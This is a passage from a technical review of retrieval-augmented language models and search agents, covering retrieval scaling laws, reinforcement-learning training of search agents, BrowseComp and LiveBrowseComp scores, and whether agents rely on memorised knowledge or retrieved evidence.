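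This number is unreliable because it comes from only two points, one of which is the highest of the five. A line through all five points reaches 1 at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If we use the same two points but plot the multiplier on a linear scale, the line reaches 1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These estimates differ by a factor of several hundred. The recalculated multipliers are the same for the two largest models, so they show no sign of reaching 1.

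The estimate is even less stable because MMLU has a maximum score, and near it a small change in score corresponds to a large change in compute. If the largest model had scored one point higher with retrieval, its multiplier would have been 3.9, and the two-point line would have reached a multiplier of 1 at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it had scored one point lower, its multiplier would have been 2.2, and the line would have reached 1 at about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

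The line also describes only one search system on one exam. Fang and colleagues retrieved passages once per question, using networks with 0.6 billion parameters, and they expect better queries and trained searching to improve the results. Large models would need to look up more on an exam with more obscure questions. The falling multiplier on MMLU is therefore reasonable evidence that retrieval adds less to the knowledge already in large models, but we can't use it to determine the model size at which a store becomes useless.

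### A scaling law for retrieval

Singh and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of text between training and a store. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave them stores of up to 20 billion tokens. Each question came with five retrieved passages. The revised version of their study fits the results with this formula:

L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀ − C·N^(−δ)·(D/N)^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR)

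L is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each test. The terms work as follows:

- A·N^(−α) is the part of the error that shrinks as the model grows.
- B·D^(−β) is the part that shrinks with more training text.
- L₀ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became.
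- C·N^(−δ)·(D/N)^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR) is the improvement from retrieval. The logarithm means that, in a store of reasonable size, each doubling adds about the same amount. If δ is positive, larger models gain less. If ζ is positive, models that have trained on more text per parameter gain less.

On Natural Questions, δ was 0.60, so a model ten times as large, with the same amount of training text per parameter, would get only a quarter of the improvement from retrieval (10^(−0.60) is about 0.25). ζ was 0.26, so ten times as much training text per parameter would cut the improvement to a little over half. Larger models gained less on seven of the nine tests, but gained more on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which test everyday reasoning.

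A formula with this many constants could fit the existing data well but predict new results poorly. On results the team held back, its average error was 6.3 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for a version in which the improvement from retrieval was the same for every model, and 9.2 percent with no retrieval term. The improvement therefore does depend on model size, but only modestly. When the team left out the 3-billion-parameter models and predicted their results from the smaller ones, the average error was 5.3 percent. This is encouraging, but it only tests extrapolation from 1 billion parameters to 3 billion.

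A store with one token for each of the model's parameters typically gave 91 percent of the largest improvement. For a model with a billion parameters, a store that size is about a third of English Wikipedia. Shao and colleagues had found that quiz scores kept rising as the store grew to 1.4 trillion tokens, so the early levelling off may partly reflect the search method. Singh and colleagues looked at some of the retrieved passages and found that they were often on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, and a small store can supply passages like that almost as well as a large one.

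They also compared a store of unseen text with one that repeated the model's training text. For models with 728 million parameters or more, the repeated text gave 72 to 92 percent of the improvement from unseen text. Fang and colleagues' results with a smaller store are consistent with this. This matters for the offloading gap because an ordinary model also gains from a store of text it has already trained on, so it could still be well ahead when both models have the same store.

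### Likelihood and accuracy

Singh and colleagues refitted the formula to the share of wrong answers on six multiple-choice tests, instead of the probability of the right answer, and the trend with model size reversed on all six.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose retrieval raises the probability that a small model assigns to the right answer from 1 percent to 5 percent, while a wrong answer stays at 10 percent. The right answer is now five times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one. In a larger model, retrieval might raise the right answer from 20 to 26 percent while the most likely wrong answer stays at 24 percent. That is an increase of less than a third, but the model now picks the right answer.

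Singh and colleagues checked this with a third measure, which compares the probabilities of the available answers instead of counting only the final choice. Its results mostly matched those for accuracy, so the reversal comes from comparing the right answer with the other answers, not just from converting a probability into a right-or-wrong score. Accuracy is the more useful measure for someone who wants correct answers, and by that measure retrieval helped more as models grew to 3 billion parameters.

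In Fang and colleagues' study, the accuracy gains from retrieval shrank as models grew from 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters. The two results are compatible if very small models can't use a passage well and very large ones need it less, in which case mid-sized models would gain the most. But the tests and training data differ, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Tests on other models and with search agents

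*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the medium-sized ones usually gained most from a larger retrieval store. On Natural Questions, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model when the larger model had a store of 22 million web pages and the smaller one had a store twice that size. When every model had the same store, the larger ones stayed ahead. The 14-billion-parameter model led the 0.6-billion-parameter one by 15.8 points with the smallest store and by 12.6 with a store twelve times as large.

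Ning and colleagues also looked separately at the questions each model had got wrong without retrieval. With the first 22 million pages, the models answered between 16 and 21 percent of these, with little difference between sizes. This fits the recalculation of Fang and colleagues' results, in which retrieval fixed a similar share of the remaining mistakes at every size.

Very small models can do much worse than that. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), models received a passage guaranteed to contain an answer they didn't know. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the exact answer 14.6 percent of the time, and a 360-million-parameter model never did. But Cornell's Co-LMLM, which is no larger, almost always used the right fact once it had found it, so the failure probably has more to do with training than size.

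Results for larger models conflict. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, report that one-step retrieval from a carefully filtered store still helped at 70 billion parameters. On medical questions, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that retrieval often lowered the scores of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and changed the scores of those with about 70 billion by no more than 1 or 2 points. *M4-RAG* (2025), which used questions about images in many languages, found that the largest models did as well without retrieval as with it. These tests used different stores and search methods, so a poor result may be due more to the retrieved passages than to the size of the model.

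The test closest to current practice comes from *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), which asked 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, a way of producing nuclear fusion by compressing fuel. The models answered closed-book and then with evidence from one of two research agents:

| Model | Closed-book | With URSA | With Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
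| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

The agents raised the smaller model's score by about 14 points and the larger model's by about 1 point, which could be chance. This is consistent with retrieval helping less when a model knows more. But GPT-5.4 still led by about 15 points when both models had the same help, so the evidence closed only about half the gap. The rest may come from knowledge the agents failed to find or from skill in using what they found, and the test can't separate the two.

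Leading models can still gain a great deal from search when they lack the facts. In *CORTEX* (2026), a single search raised the scores of eight leading models by 0.3 to 37.6 points on questions that link two documents. It is also unclear how model size affects multi-step search. *AutoSearch* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving with more searches, while larger models peaked after two or three. In *MemSearch-o1* (2026), however, the smallest models couldn't follow the search instructions, and larger ones were more accurate.

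### Models that never learned the facts

Fang and colleagues' models had trained on the same text that was in their retrieval store. Singh and colleagues used unseen pages for most of their tests, but those pages came from the same web collection as the training text, and a fact that appears on one page usually appears on others. In both studies, larger models had already learned more of what was in the store, which is probably the main reason they gained less from retrieval.

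That reason wouldn't apply to an offloaded model. Suppose a developer removes everything about drug interactions from the training text and puts it in a store. An ordinary model with 70 billion parameters has probably learned that grapefruit is dangerous with simvastatin, so a page about it adds little. A model of the same size trained without that text needs the page as much as a tiny model does. Making the model larger won't supply the missing fact unless the model can infer it from something else. So the store could stay just as valuable to offloaded models as they grow, even if the multiplier falls for ordinary ones.

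It is also compatible with an offloading gap that never closes. The model without pharmacology might find the right page and still misjudge it, because it doesn't know which doses are normal or which side effects are serious. To find out, someone would have to train models of several sizes with and without the subject, then let them all search the same store as many times as they need. If the gap shrank with size, better reading and reasoning would be making up for the missing background. If it widened, the models trained on the subject would be getting more out of the same pages because of what they already knew.

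## How search agents improved from 2024 to 2026

Most of the retrieval systems compared so far fetched passages once per question, while a search agent can search dozens of times. ReAct proposed the basic method in 2022, which is to have a language model alternate between reasoning and using tools. In early 2025, several teams began using reinforcement learning to train models to do this. In August 2025, GPT-5 answered barely half the questions correctly on a test where the leading models now get about nine in ten right.

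### The search loop

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ABSeeker*, give an example question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe. The question never names the brand. Its clues lead to ceramides (an ingredient), to L'Oréal, which bought the brand, and to L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller, who graduated in 1904. An agent would work on it roughly like this:

1. Plan: it picks a clue to start with, such as the ingredient.
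2. Query: it writes a search and gets back titles and short extracts.
3. Read: it opens a promising page, or has another model summarise it.
4. Revise: it checks its candidates against the remaining clues, drops those that don't fit, and returns to step 1 if anything is unresolved.
5. Answer: it stops when the evidence seems sufficient or its budget runs out.

Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Question's Gambit*, write the history of a search after t steps as:

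Hₜ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here r is the model's reasoning, a is its action (a search, for example) and o is what the tool returns. The model bases each new step on the whole history, so a bad early search can mislead it for the rest of the task.

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a second copy of the model to try to prevent this by looking for evidence against each candidate answer. In one example, the main agent had settled on Alibaba. The second copy found that the company's listing year and two details about its finance chief didn't match the question, and the main agent switched to VNET, the right answer.

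A long history can also fill the context window, so some agents summarise the history from time to time, and others clear it and start again. These methods, called context management, make a large difference to the scores below.

### Training with reinforcement learning

Training usually begins with imitation. Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,500 recorded searches, including 3,000 that had ended in a wrong answer. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model runs its own searches and receives a reward for good ones. A common method, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same question, gives each a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the group:

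A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, A is 0 for each, and the question contributes nothing to training. Dou and colleagues found that about 66 percent of their groups had identical rewards.

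Both teams therefore reward individual steps as well. Lu and colleagues give a larger model the right answer and have it search backwards for the clues that a good search should find. Every step starts with 1 point. Finding or confirming a clue adds 0.8, ruling out a wrong candidate adds 0.4, and wrongly dismissing a clue subtracts 0.8. A right final answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1, and the total for a step stays between 0 and 2.

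In one attempt at the CeraVe question, the agent earned 1.8 points at step 22 for connecting ceramides to CeraVe. It earned only 0.2 points at step 56, when it abandoned that evidence and returned to a wrong candidate, and 0 at step 64, when it gave a wrong answer. An all-or-nothing reward would have discouraged step 22 along with the mistakes. Training with step rewards led to a score of 37.3 percent on BrowseComp, compared with 33.5 percent for ordinary GRPO from the same starting model.

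Both teams exclude search results from the training loss, as the Cornell group did with its database replies, so training doesn't push the model to memorise the pages it reads.

### BrowseComp

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 1,266 questions with short answers that are difficult for both people and models to find. This is because each question gives several clues to its subject instead of naming it, and many candidates fit some of the clues. The answers are easy to check because a marker only has to compare them with the key. A model may know some of the answers without searching.

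OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, gives some of the latest scores. The others in this table come from a developer's own report or from comparison tables by other researchers:

| Model | Date | BrowseComp (%) | Score reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 54.9 | Lu and colleagues; Dou and colleagues |
| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 69.0 | its developer, StepFun |
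| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 75.9 | Lu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 83.7 | Dou and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87.4 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5 | OpenAI |

Differences in how people ran the test can't explain a rise of more than 36 points in 13 months, but smaller differences in score may mean little. OpenAI reports the highest score its models reached at any level of effort, so the budget isn't fixed. StepFun (2026) states in *Step 3.5 Flash* that the model's score depends on context management. The search tools also differ, and the web has changed since 2025. Astra's lead of 0.7 points over Opus 5 is therefore weak evidence that it searches better.

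Second-hand tables can also contain mistakes. Dou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both list a score of 85.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Dou and colleagues put it under BrowseComp, while Lu and colleagues put it under BrowseComp-ZH, a separate test in Chinese. At least one of the tables is probably wrong, so the table above leaves the score out.

### Small agents against large ones

Most of the small agents below are models that researchers trained specifically for search. The dates are those of the reports that introduced them:

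| Agent | Date | Parameters | BrowseComp (%) | Context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | July 2025 | 32B | 10.5 | unclear |
| WebExplorer | September 2025 | 8B | 15.7 | unclear |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | October 2025 | 30B | 43.4 | no |
| MiroThinker | November 2025 | 8B | 31.1 | unclear |
| AgentCPM-Explore | February 2026 | 4B | 24.1 | no |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | March 2026 | 30B | 67.9 | yes |
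| DR-Venus | April 2026 | 4B | 29.1 | no |
| QUEST | May 2026 | 4B | 40.0 | yes |
| ABSeeker | August 2026 | 4B | 37.3 | no |
| ABSeeker | August 2026 | 4B | 55.3 | yes |
| FALCA | October 2026 | 4B | 56.0 | yes |

A 4-billion-parameter agent in August 2026 did about as well as GPT-5 had a year earlier. This supports Karpathy's idea of a small core, but by then the large models were scoring about 90 percent.

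The gap between 4B agents and frontier models narrowed in 2026, but how much depends on whether the agents used context management. In February, AgentCPM-Explore, which had no context management, trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by about 60 points. By the autumn, FALCA trailed GPT-6 Astra by 35.5 points. Without context management, ABSeeker trailed Astra by 54 points, so under the same conditions the gap narrowed by only about 5 points.

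Even that may be generous, because a model that already scores 84 percent has little room to improve. From Opus 4.6 to Astra, the share of questions missed fell by almost half, from 16.3 to 8.5 percent. From AgentCPM-Explore to ABSeeker without context management, it fell by about a sixth, from 75.9 to 62.7 percent.

The gap between 30B agents and frontier models shows no sign of narrowing. Tongyi DeepResearch was 11.5 points behind GPT-5 in 2025, and MiroThinker-1.7-mini was 15.8 points behind Opus 4.6 in spring 2026. There is less evidence for 8B agents. *IterSynth* (2026) reports that its 8B agent averaged 50.7 percent across five search tests, higher than several 30B agents, and scored 55.4 on BrowseComp-ZH. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) claims that its 4B agent matches or beats 8B agents, but the agent scored 7 points lower than the 8B MiroThinker on BrowseComp.

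The largest single improvement among the small agents came when Lu and colleagues let ABSeeker discard its accumulated history up to five times. Its score rose by 18 points with the same weights, whereas their reinforcement learning had added 6.5 points. Dou and colleagues found that FALCA completed half of its successful searches within 20 rounds but needed 120 to complete 89 percent of them. A small agent evidently benefits greatly from extra attempts, although each one takes time and computation.

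The table also understates the size of some systems. FALCA uses a separate model with 35 billion parameters to summarise web pages. Its search tool queries a local index instead of a commercial search engine. The underlying models improved too. In Dou and colleagues' table, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scores 32.7 before they train it, already more than AgentCPM-Explore.

### Separating the retriever from the model

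When an agent searches the live web, its results depend on both the search engine and the model. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. They had OpenAI's o3 look for pages supporting each known answer, and 14 students then spent more than 400 hours checking those pages. The collection also includes many pages on related subjects that don't contain the answer.

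They tested each model with two retrievers. BM25 is an old method that matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares vectors. Each search returned the opening 512 tokens of five documents. The number of searches is for the runs with the second retriever:

| Model | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
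| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 21.1 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, low effort | 9.5 | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 4.1 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

The better retriever added 7 to 21 points for these models. Replacing Qwen3-32B with GPT-5 added more than 50 points with either retriever, so the model mattered more than the retriever.

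OpenAI's two openly released gpt-oss models show how far more searching can make up for smaller size. The 20B model at high effort beat the 120B model at low effort by almost 10 points. But when both ran at high effort, the larger model led by 8 points while making fewer searches. A developer can close some of the gap by having the smaller model search more, but the larger model can also search more.

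Chen and colleagues then gave two models all the supporting documents, so neither had to search. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3 percent. Qwen missed about 6 percent of the questions because the documents were too long for its context window. GPT-4.1 had led by 25 points when the models had to search, so most of its advantage came from finding the evidence. Qwen searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool.

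Training can correct much of that. *Octopus* (2026) tested the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B on the same documents with BM25. As a single agent with a short context window, the model scored about 25 percent, and reinforcement learning with a longer window raised that to 32.1. Training it instead to split the work among parallel branches raised the score to 49.6. That approaches GPT-5's 55.9 with the same retriever, although *Octopus* returns ten results per search instead of five. Giving the model the branching tools without training it to use them made almost no difference.

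BM25 also turned out to be less of a limitation than the 2025 results suggested. In tests reported by Hamidi Rad and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 83.1 percent with BM25 in a system that let it look through more results and read whole documents. Its searches turned up 95 percent of the supporting documents, compared with 62 percent for GPT-5 in the original tests. Both the model and the surrounding system had changed, so we can't credit either one with the whole improvement. (Hamidi Rad and colleagues also list GPT-5's BM25 score as 58.3, while Chen and colleagues give 55.9.)

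The paper's own method changes only the first search. The model breaks the question into clues, about ten on average, and the system searches for each one separately. It then merges the results, ranks them against the full question and gives the model the top five documents. With this change, GPT-5.5's score rose from 83.1 to 90.5 percent, and the lighter GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 68.1 to 79.0 percent.

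The lighter model, GPT-5.4-mini, gained more points than GPT-5.5, which narrowed the gap between them, but it also had more mistakes to fix. The new first search eliminated 34 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes and 44 percent of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 still got 79 questions wrong. In only three of these did the search find no document containing the answer. In 53, at least one such document appeared in the results, but the model never opened or cited it. In the other 23, the model used such a document and still answered incorrectly. For a strong agent on this test, choosing and interpreting evidence is now a bigger problem than retrieving it.

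### Which agent in a team needs the larger model

Some systems divide a question among several agents. In *Think Big, Search Small* (July 2026), Cai, Zhao and Li studied which of these agents benefits most from a larger model. In their system, a main agent splits the question into smaller ones, sub-agents search for the answers, and a third model, always Qwen3-32B, writes the final answer from the sub-agents' reports. They tested the system on five sets of questions, most of which require combining several facts, and the sub-agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

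With a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the sub-agent, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 27.9 percent with a 1.7B main agent to 33.9 percent with a 32B one and 39.2 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main agent, varying the sub-agent over the same range raised the score only from 39.2 to 41.8 percent. Training the 1.7B sub-agent on selected searches by a stronger model also raised the score to 41.8 percent.

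The untrained 1.7B model's main weakness was that it almost never searched again when its first search failed. It made a second search in 11 of 6,348 cases, while the stronger model did so in about 40 percent. The training seems to have taught it to search again when necessary.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, a Scottish earl. The large main agent asked for his father and then for his father's mother. The 1.7B main agent asked for his mother instead, so the search went wrong even though the sub-agent answered every lookup correctly.

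This supports part of each side's argument. Small models can do the lookups, as Karpathy would expect, but planning benefits from a larger one. Cai and colleagues suggest that planning takes broad world knowledge as well as reasoning, but their experiment doesn't separate the two. The mistake about the grandmother was a failure of reasoning, since the model could look up any fact about the family that it lacked. On other questions, a large main agent might plan better because it already partly knows the answer. Cai and colleagues removed 256 questions that the main agent answered without searching, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

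### Humanity's Last Exam

BrowseComp asks for facts that someone could recognise once they were found. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by specialists in many academic fields, and finding the right page is often only the beginning. OpenAI gives these scores for models that could use tools:

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
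| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | 57.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | 63.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | 63.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0 |

Astra scores highest on BrowseComp and lowest on the exam, so skill at finding obscure facts doesn't carry over directly to expert questions. The three Claude models may do better on the exam because they have more expertise, although Astra outscores all of them on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Different tools or strengths in particular subjects could also explain the result.

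OpenAI's table lists the models' scores only with tools, so we can't measure how much the tools add. The fusion research test in the previous section compared the same models with and without tools, and research agents helped the smaller model far more than they helped GPT-5.4.

### Search skill and stored knowledge

Search improved greatly over this period, but mostly in models whose parametric knowledge also grew. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, recalled far more facts on SimpleQA Verified than Gemini 2.5 Pro. StepFun's model has 196 billion parameters but uses only 11 billion for each token. StepFun reports that before any agent training the model scored 31.6 percent on SimpleQA, more than a DeepSeek model three times its size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 397B model recalls far more facts closed-book than the 4B model and scored much higher on BrowseComp (78.6 percent against 32.7). We can't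 determine from these scores how much the larger model's extra knowledge helps it search.

The small agents give a cleaner comparison. Li found that models of a given size had not become better at recalling obscure facts over time, so extra knowledge probably explains little of the rise from 24.1 to 37.3 percent among 4B agents without context management. This is reasonable evidence that agents can get better at searching while the amount of factual knowledge in their weights stays about the same. It doesn't show what would happen if the weights held less knowledge, because these agents were built on ordinary models that had already learned a great many facts.

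## Whether agents can search for what they do not already know

A search agent can find an answer by following evidence from page to page, or it can guess the answer from its weights and then search for confirmation. BrowseComp, the test on which the leading agents now score about 90 percent, gives both the same credit. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu tried to measure how much of the score comes from guessing. They use the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for guessing from the weights and using search mainly to confirm the guess.

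### Signs that agents guess first

The researchers first tested six models without tools. Each model had four attempts at each question and got credit if any attempt was right. On BrowseComp, the models scored between 20.4 and 44.5 percent. Allowing four attempts and telling the models to commit to a best guess both inflate these scores. But BrowseComp's answers are too obscure for many lucky guesses, so the models must have known a good deal.

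The knowledge in the models' weights mattered less once they could search. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20.4 percent. Search added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 points to DeepSeek's, which left DeepSeek only about 3 points behind.

Next, the researchers left the search tool in place but removed the evidence. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which comes with a fixed collection of documents, and deleted every document that supported an answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant or misleading. These are the best-of-four scores, in percent:

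| Model | No tools | Search without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with this kind of search than with none. The researchers conclude that agents use search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. But the result could also mean that the agents trusted search too much. An agent that relied mainly on memory would have kept its original answer when the documents didn't help, and would have scored about as well as it did without search. These agents often gave up correct answers. A user may prefer an agent that gives up answers it can't support, since an answer without a source is hard to trust.

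The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told the models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the standard search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. Some of the drop may come from models following the search prompt's instruction.

Finally, the researchers traced where the agents' queries came from. They counted a query as the model's own if its key information first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result. For every model they traced, more than half of the queries were its own, and the share passed 60 percent in later rounds. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 percent of the time.

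This method can't distinguish a blind guess from a good inference. In the CeraVe question described earlier, an agent might read about ceramides in skin creams and think of L'Oréal, although no page had mentioned the company. The next query would count as the model's own, even though the page had prompted it. An agent that knew nothing about cosmetics companies couldn't make that inference, but it could search for a list of them.

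### Questions about the last 90 days

To make guessing useless, the researchers commissioned 335 new questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from six databases covering news, films, video games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The researchers picked obscure entries because a model might learn about a famous event soon after it happens.

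One of their examples asks for the title of a film by two production companies, one named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every budget starts from zero. The film is about diaspora and the search for a home, and one artist directed it and played the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Three people who had not written the question then tried to solve it, and the researchers discarded it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. They also discarded questions whose recent facts turned out to be available in older sources. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent on the final set. With tools, the models had these average scores over four attempts:

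| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
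| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but in the table it ranges from 13.8 to 35.8 and averages 28.6. None of the models used context management, which would probably have raised their scores. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

To check whether the new questions were simply harder, the researchers had people try both sets, using only web search and spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The people solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is a good control, but it doesn't rule out every other cause. All the agents used the same search service, which may cover obscure new pages less well than old ones. Some BrowseComp answers have also leaked into public data, so the leak, rather than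 general knowledge, may have raised scores on that set.

Despite the drop, eight of the eleven agents did at least slightly better than people on the new questions. So agents are about as good as a patient person at finding things they don't already know. On BrowseComp they look about twice as good as people, but some of that lead comes from what they already know.

There is only weak evidence that the models that knew the most BrowseComp answers lost the most points, as they should have if stored answers fully explained the losses. MiniMax M2.5 knew nearly twice as many answers as GLM 5.1, but its score fell slightly less.

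The researchers also say that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on the new questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two tests (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of the change in order comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. The correlation for the other ten models is about 0.9, so the agents that were best at finding old facts were mostly the best at finding new ones too.

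*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on a separate set of 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. AI agents wrote the questions, and the answers depend on information from 2026. On the English questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 percent without tools and 46.2 percent with them. People given two hours per question solved 24 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 28.4 points lower on EvoBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, so its small drop on LiveBrowseComp may have been a fluke.

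Larger models were better at finding answers that none of them knew. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, no model scored above 2.9 percent on the English questions without tools. With tools, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 25.0 percent and the 397-billion-parameter model scored 42.0 percent. The larger model may have searched better because it had more background knowledge or because it planned and reasoned better. The absolute scores are probably too low, because Wang and colleagues limited agents to 40 tool calls and about one in eight sampled questions failed a human check.

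### What this implies for a model that knows less

These results fit two opposite predictions about an offloaded model. One is that it would search badly. Ordinary agents take most of their queries from their own ideas and do much worse when they can't guess the answer. An offloaded model couldn't guess any of the facts its developers had removed, and it would have fewer ideas to start from.

An offloaded model might instead search better, because models with stored knowledge tend to rely on it rather than on what they read. The agents made no use of most of the supporting evidence they found. A model with no guess to confirm would have to rely more on that evidence. Training could also encourage this, because reinforcement learning usually rewards a right answer whether it came from memory or from evidence. A model that guesses well therefore learns to keep guessing, while an offloaded model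 would rarely guess right and would get most of its rewards by reading.

Recent questions can't test either prediction properly, because they remove only one kind of knowledge. In the film question, the model's weights contain nothing about the film, but they still contain what zero-based budgeting is and where to look for obscure films. Offloading a whole subject may remove that background too, so the drop on LiveBrowseComp could understate how much offloading harms search. The drop could also overstate the harm, because the agents learned to search with memory available and might have learned to search better without it.

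### When a model ignores the index

A simpler experiment gives some support to the idea that knowledge crowds out reading. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) compared ways of finding an entry in a store too large to read at once. If the store has N pages in random order, a model must read (N + 1)/2 of them on average. With a tree index, in which each page points to b others, it needs at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1 reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 500 pages and b = 10, that is 4 reads instead of about 250.

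Mainen then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, look up entries of three kinds. Some were random codes. Some were numbers with obvious values (item 247 had the value 247). The others were one-sentence encyclopedia facts about words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene", which the model had almost certainly seen in training. A one-level index listed every page. A two-level index listed sections of ten pages, and each section had its own list. The model gave the right answer this often, in percent:

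| Entries in the store | Codes, two-level | Numbers, two-level | Encyclopedia, two-level | Encyclopedia, one-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 200 | 95 | 100 | 27 | 100 |
| 500 | 90 | 100 | 43 | 90 |

With 200 encyclopedia entries, the model used up its 100,000-token budget in 22 of 30 attempts, and in most attempts it never opened a page of entries. Mainen thinks the model recognised the subject and kept producing answers from memory instead of following the lookup steps. He recommends using language models to build indexes and ordinary software to follow them.

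The last column makes this explanation less convincing. The model looked up the same familiar facts almost perfectly with a one-level index, so familiarity alone didn't stop it from reading. It also looked up the numbers every time, although it could have worked them out without opening a page.

Familiar content may cause trouble only when the procedure is long. Each page held ten entries and each section held 100, so the model first had to choose between sections with a store of 200 entries. Accuracy on the encyclopedia collapsed at that size. The model may have had trouble choosing a section by alphabetical order, though it managed to use alphabetical order in the one-level index.

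With both 200 and 500 encyclopedia entries, every failed attempt ran out of tokens. The model got stuck, but it didn't submit wrong answers from memory. Mainen repeated parts of the experiment, using only random codes, with the much stronger GPT-5.4, which made no mistakes. Whether a newer model would get stuck on familiar facts is unknown.

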